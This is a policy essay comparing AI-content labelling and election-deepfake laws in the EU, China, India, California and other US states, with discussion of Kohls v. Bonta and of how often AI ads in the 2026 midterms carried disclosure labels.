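A platform that breaks the rules risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post, rather than facing a fixed fine. The same amendments cut the deadline for removing unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. The short deadline and the risk of liability give platforms good reason to remove a joke that might be unlawful before assessing whether it is.

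### California

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden record in the pictures, video and audio their generators make, identifying the company, the system, the time of creation and the item. They must also let users add a visible label, and they must offer a free detection tool. Indicator found in August 2026 that several AI companies did not appear to have one.

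The Act does not exempt satire, but the hidden record does not interfere with the joke. The Act also bars the detection tool from displaying personal information found in a file, which gives anonymous satirists some protection. Companies face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

The Act does not require the person who posts a picture to do anything. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users any provenance data they find in a file and stop knowingly removing it.

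### One meme under four sets of rules

Suppose someone uses a popular image generator to make a picture of their country's finance minister asleep at a desk, adds a caption about unemployment, and posts the meme on a large platform under their own name. They are a private person and nobody is paying them. The table shows what the labelling rules would require if the image is an obvious cartoon and if it looks like a photograph.

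| | Obvious cartoon | Realistic picture |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | The generator adds a machine-readable mark | The same, and the person who posts it has no duty |
| **China** | The generator adds a visible label and metadata, the person declares the use of AI, and the platform labels the post | The same |
| **India** | Probably nothing | The generator adds a visible label and metadata, the person declares the use of AI, and the platform checks and labels the post |
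| **California** | The generator adds a hidden record and offers a visible label | The same |

In the EU, a political party that made the realistic version would have to disclose that it used AI, though it could do so more discreetly if the picture was evidently satirical. In California, a separate law, AB 2355, requires political committees' AI-made advertisements to carry the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

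A meme needs the same labels whether its unemployment figure is correct or false. A person who draws the minister by hand does not need to label the drawing.

A correctly labelled meme could still be illegal. Chinese rules on synthetic media also ban content that harms the nation's image, so officials could object to the joke itself. India requires tool-makers to try to prevent unlawful fakes that misrepresent a real person's conduct in a way likely to deceive. A tool-maker might therefore block the realistic picture instead of labelling it.

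### Election laws in American states

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political advertising (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026), but many states have their own laws. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) reports that about 29 states have such laws in effect, while Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* cites a count of 31 by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

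Disclosure laws, the most common kind, require a clear label on political advertisements that contain deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the metadata. Other states ban some deepfakes. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that Minnesota and Texas ban them for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland bans them all year.

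The duty usually falls on whoever makes or distributes the advertisement. Pluribus News adds that candidates can often go to court over an advertisement that breaks the rules. In Texas, breaking the ban is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail. Many of the laws explicitly exempt satire, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, but someone still has to decide what counts.

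### *Kohls v. Bonta*

The leading American case on AI parody began with a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted it on 26 July 2024, narrated by an AI imitation of Harris's voice. The voice called Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that anyone who criticised her was sexist and racist. Kohls had labelled the video as a parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Elon Musk then shared it with his millions of followers without mentioning that it was a parody.

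California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on 17 September signed two bills about election deepfakes. Kohls sued minutes later. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, Musk's company X Corp. and others also sued, and the court combined their cases with Kohls'.

The first law, AB 2839, targeted people who distribute election material. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* explains that the law applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days after. It banned content that a reasonable person would wrongly take as authentic and that was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. Satire was allowed only with a disclaimer that it had been manipulated.

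The second, AB 2655, was aimed at large platforms. It would have required them to remove election deepfakes that users reported.

Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). He struck it down on 29 August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). His first step was to decide how strictly to judge the law. He found that it favoured some speech over other speech in three ways:

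- It applied only to certain topics, such as candidates and voting machines.
- It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not those that helped one.
- It let candidates and broadcasters publish deceptive content with a disclaimer, while banning the same content from most other people.

American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to such laws, which means the state must have a compelling reason and must restrict speech as little as possible. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling reason, but he thought California had less restrictive options. People could already sue for defamation, and the state could have limited the law to provably false statements about when, where and how to vote. He also pointed to fact-checking, public education and the freedom to answer back.

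One alternative Mendez cited was Community Notes, which the plaintiffs' expert described as a scalable solution already in use. That description was too optimistic, since most proposed notes are never shown. But under strict scrutiny California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it had not.

### Does a compulsory label kill the joke?

California argued that the law did not threaten satirists, because their work did not claim to be authentic and they could always add the disclaimer. Mendez rejected both points. Some viewers had believed the plaintiffs' parodies, and the state had said earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. Satirists would therefore feel they had to add the disclaimer to be safe.

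The disclaimer had to be so large that it would often have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer for parody "would kill the joke". That seems right for a notice that large, but nobody appears to have tested whether a small one makes a political meme less funny. Some satirists are willing to use a disclaimer. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reports that an advertisement showing Congressman Thomas Massie in an AI-generated romance with two left-wing congresswomen opened with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI.

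The EU's lighter duty avoids the problem of the disclosure's size, since it lets satirists choose a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. It might still fail in an American court. Mendez objected to requiring a disclosure at all, as well as to its size, because he thought speakers, not the government, should decide what to say and how to say it. In his view, even a law that only requires people to disclose a fact must pass strict scrutiny if it applies to political satire.

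He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please that candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the candidate's chances. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, which had prompted the governor to call for such a law, the lawyer took no position.

### Appeals and later cases

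Mendez had already ruled against AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That ruling was based on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so it did not settle whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech would allow a similar law.

California appealed in September 2025. The appeal seems to concern only AB 2655, the subject of both the March 2026 brief by Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a conservative legal group, and X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. The ruling on AB 2839 therefore remains in place, but because it came from a trial court, it does not bind judges in other states.

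Some of those judges have nevertheless reached similar conclusions. Axios reports that a court struck down Hawaii's law on First Amendment grounds. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 a federal judge in Montana sided with a political action committee accused of breaking that state's new law on election deepfakes.

Kohls was less successful in Minnesota, where he and a state legislator challenged a ban on deepfakes meant to influence an election. In January 2025 the judge refused to block the law while the case continued. She reasoned that it probably did not apply to Kohls' videos, because he labelled them as parody and no reasonable person would take them as real. The parody label, which Mendez would not let California require, helped protect Kohls from the Minnesota law but also kept him from getting it blocked.

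### Disclosure in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections were the first major test of most of these state laws. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising, counted how many of the ads disclosed their use of AI.

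| Count | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million | More than 70% |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). For October, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the number of advertisements and the spending, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the share without a disclaimer.

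Disclosure became less common as more campaigns used AI. The September list had 131 more advertisements than the May list, and if the researchers did not reclassify the earlier ones, about 73% of the additions had no disclaimer. Undisclosed advertisements also cost more on average, making up 69% of the September list but 78% of the spending.

The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher. The researchers found AI advertisements partly by searching for AI disclaimers, so they were more likely to find those that had one. An advertisement with convincing AI footage and no disclaimer could easily escape notice.

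But these figures measure how many advertisements lacked a disclaimer, not how many broke the law. The Wesleyan Media Project counted any advertisement generated or enhanced with AI, while many state laws cover only deceptive depictions of candidates, and often only close to an election. Its September report did not sort the advertisements by the law that applied to them, and nobody else appears to have done so. It is therefore unclear how many of the roughly 155 advertisements without a disclaimer in the October list were illegal.

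A political ad made with AI can fall outside a deepfake law because of its timing or its content. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that on 21 January, Senator John Cornyn of Texas posted an AI video, without any disclosure, that portrayed his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". Texas bans election deepfakes only in the last 30 days before a vote, and the primary was 41 days away. Critics accused Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic candidate in Texas, of using AI to make a crowd look bigger. A law that covers only harmful depictions of a candidate would miss flattering fakes of this kind.

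Oregon's 2024 disclosure law applied to candidates' AI advertisements, but enforcement came too late to affect the vote. OPB (2026) reported in July that state officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood had broken the law with a series of AI videos. He had already lost his primary in May.

In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Ridout and Franz, two of the Wesleyan project's directors, blame the patchwork of state laws for the lack of disclosure. That is probably part of the explanation, but weak enforcement may matter as well, since *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that state laws had not stopped the problem. A campaign that expects an investigation only after the election, if at all, has little reason to worry about a missing label.

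### Whom can these laws restrain?

American election laws can do very little about a propagandist in Tehran. Rules for toolmakers are more likely to work, because a foreign operator may use a generator whose maker is subject to them. The Matryoshka operation, for example, apparently used Flux, which is made by a German company. But anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight version of Flux can keep making unmarked images with it, whatever EU law requires of the company.

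This leaves most of the burden with people who were not trying to deceive anyone. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt in August 2026, argues that the EU's rules target a threat that never really materialised and will mostly burden those who use the tools properly. His main example is text watermarking, which can affect anyone who uses a chatbot to write. The objection is weaker for pictures, since a hidden mark has little effect on an honest user as long as it does not identify them.

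Governments also make propaganda, so they may not judge other people's fairly. No federal rule required an AI label on the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. The EU's rules cover public authorities, so a ministry that posted a realistic fake would have to disclose it. But the regulator enforcing the rule might belong to the same government. The danger is greater where officials can also order posts removed, as in China and India, because they could treat a joke about themselves as a deception.

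An exemption for satire gives propagandists an obvious excuse. The makers of the Iranian Lego videos could call them satire with some justification, and White House officials called the altered photograph a meme. Exempting cartoons from AI labels probably does little harm, since viewers already know that a Lego Trump is not real. Exempting realistic fakes is riskier, because their makers can claim afterwards that they were joking. The EU's requirement that the satire be evident addresses this risk better than a test of the maker's intent.

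Legal risk restrains some people, including the Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed. They feared arrest or a lawsuit, which is very different from a small penalty for a missing label. The same fear can silence honest satirists, especially if they cannot tell in advance what is illegal.

A narrow law, such as the one about voting procedures that Mendez suggested, might therefore deter more deception and less satire than a broad one. A campaign would know that it could not post a false election date, and a court could check the date without deciding whether the post was funny. Such a law would not cover the meme of the sleeping minister, even if the unemployment figure in the caption was false.
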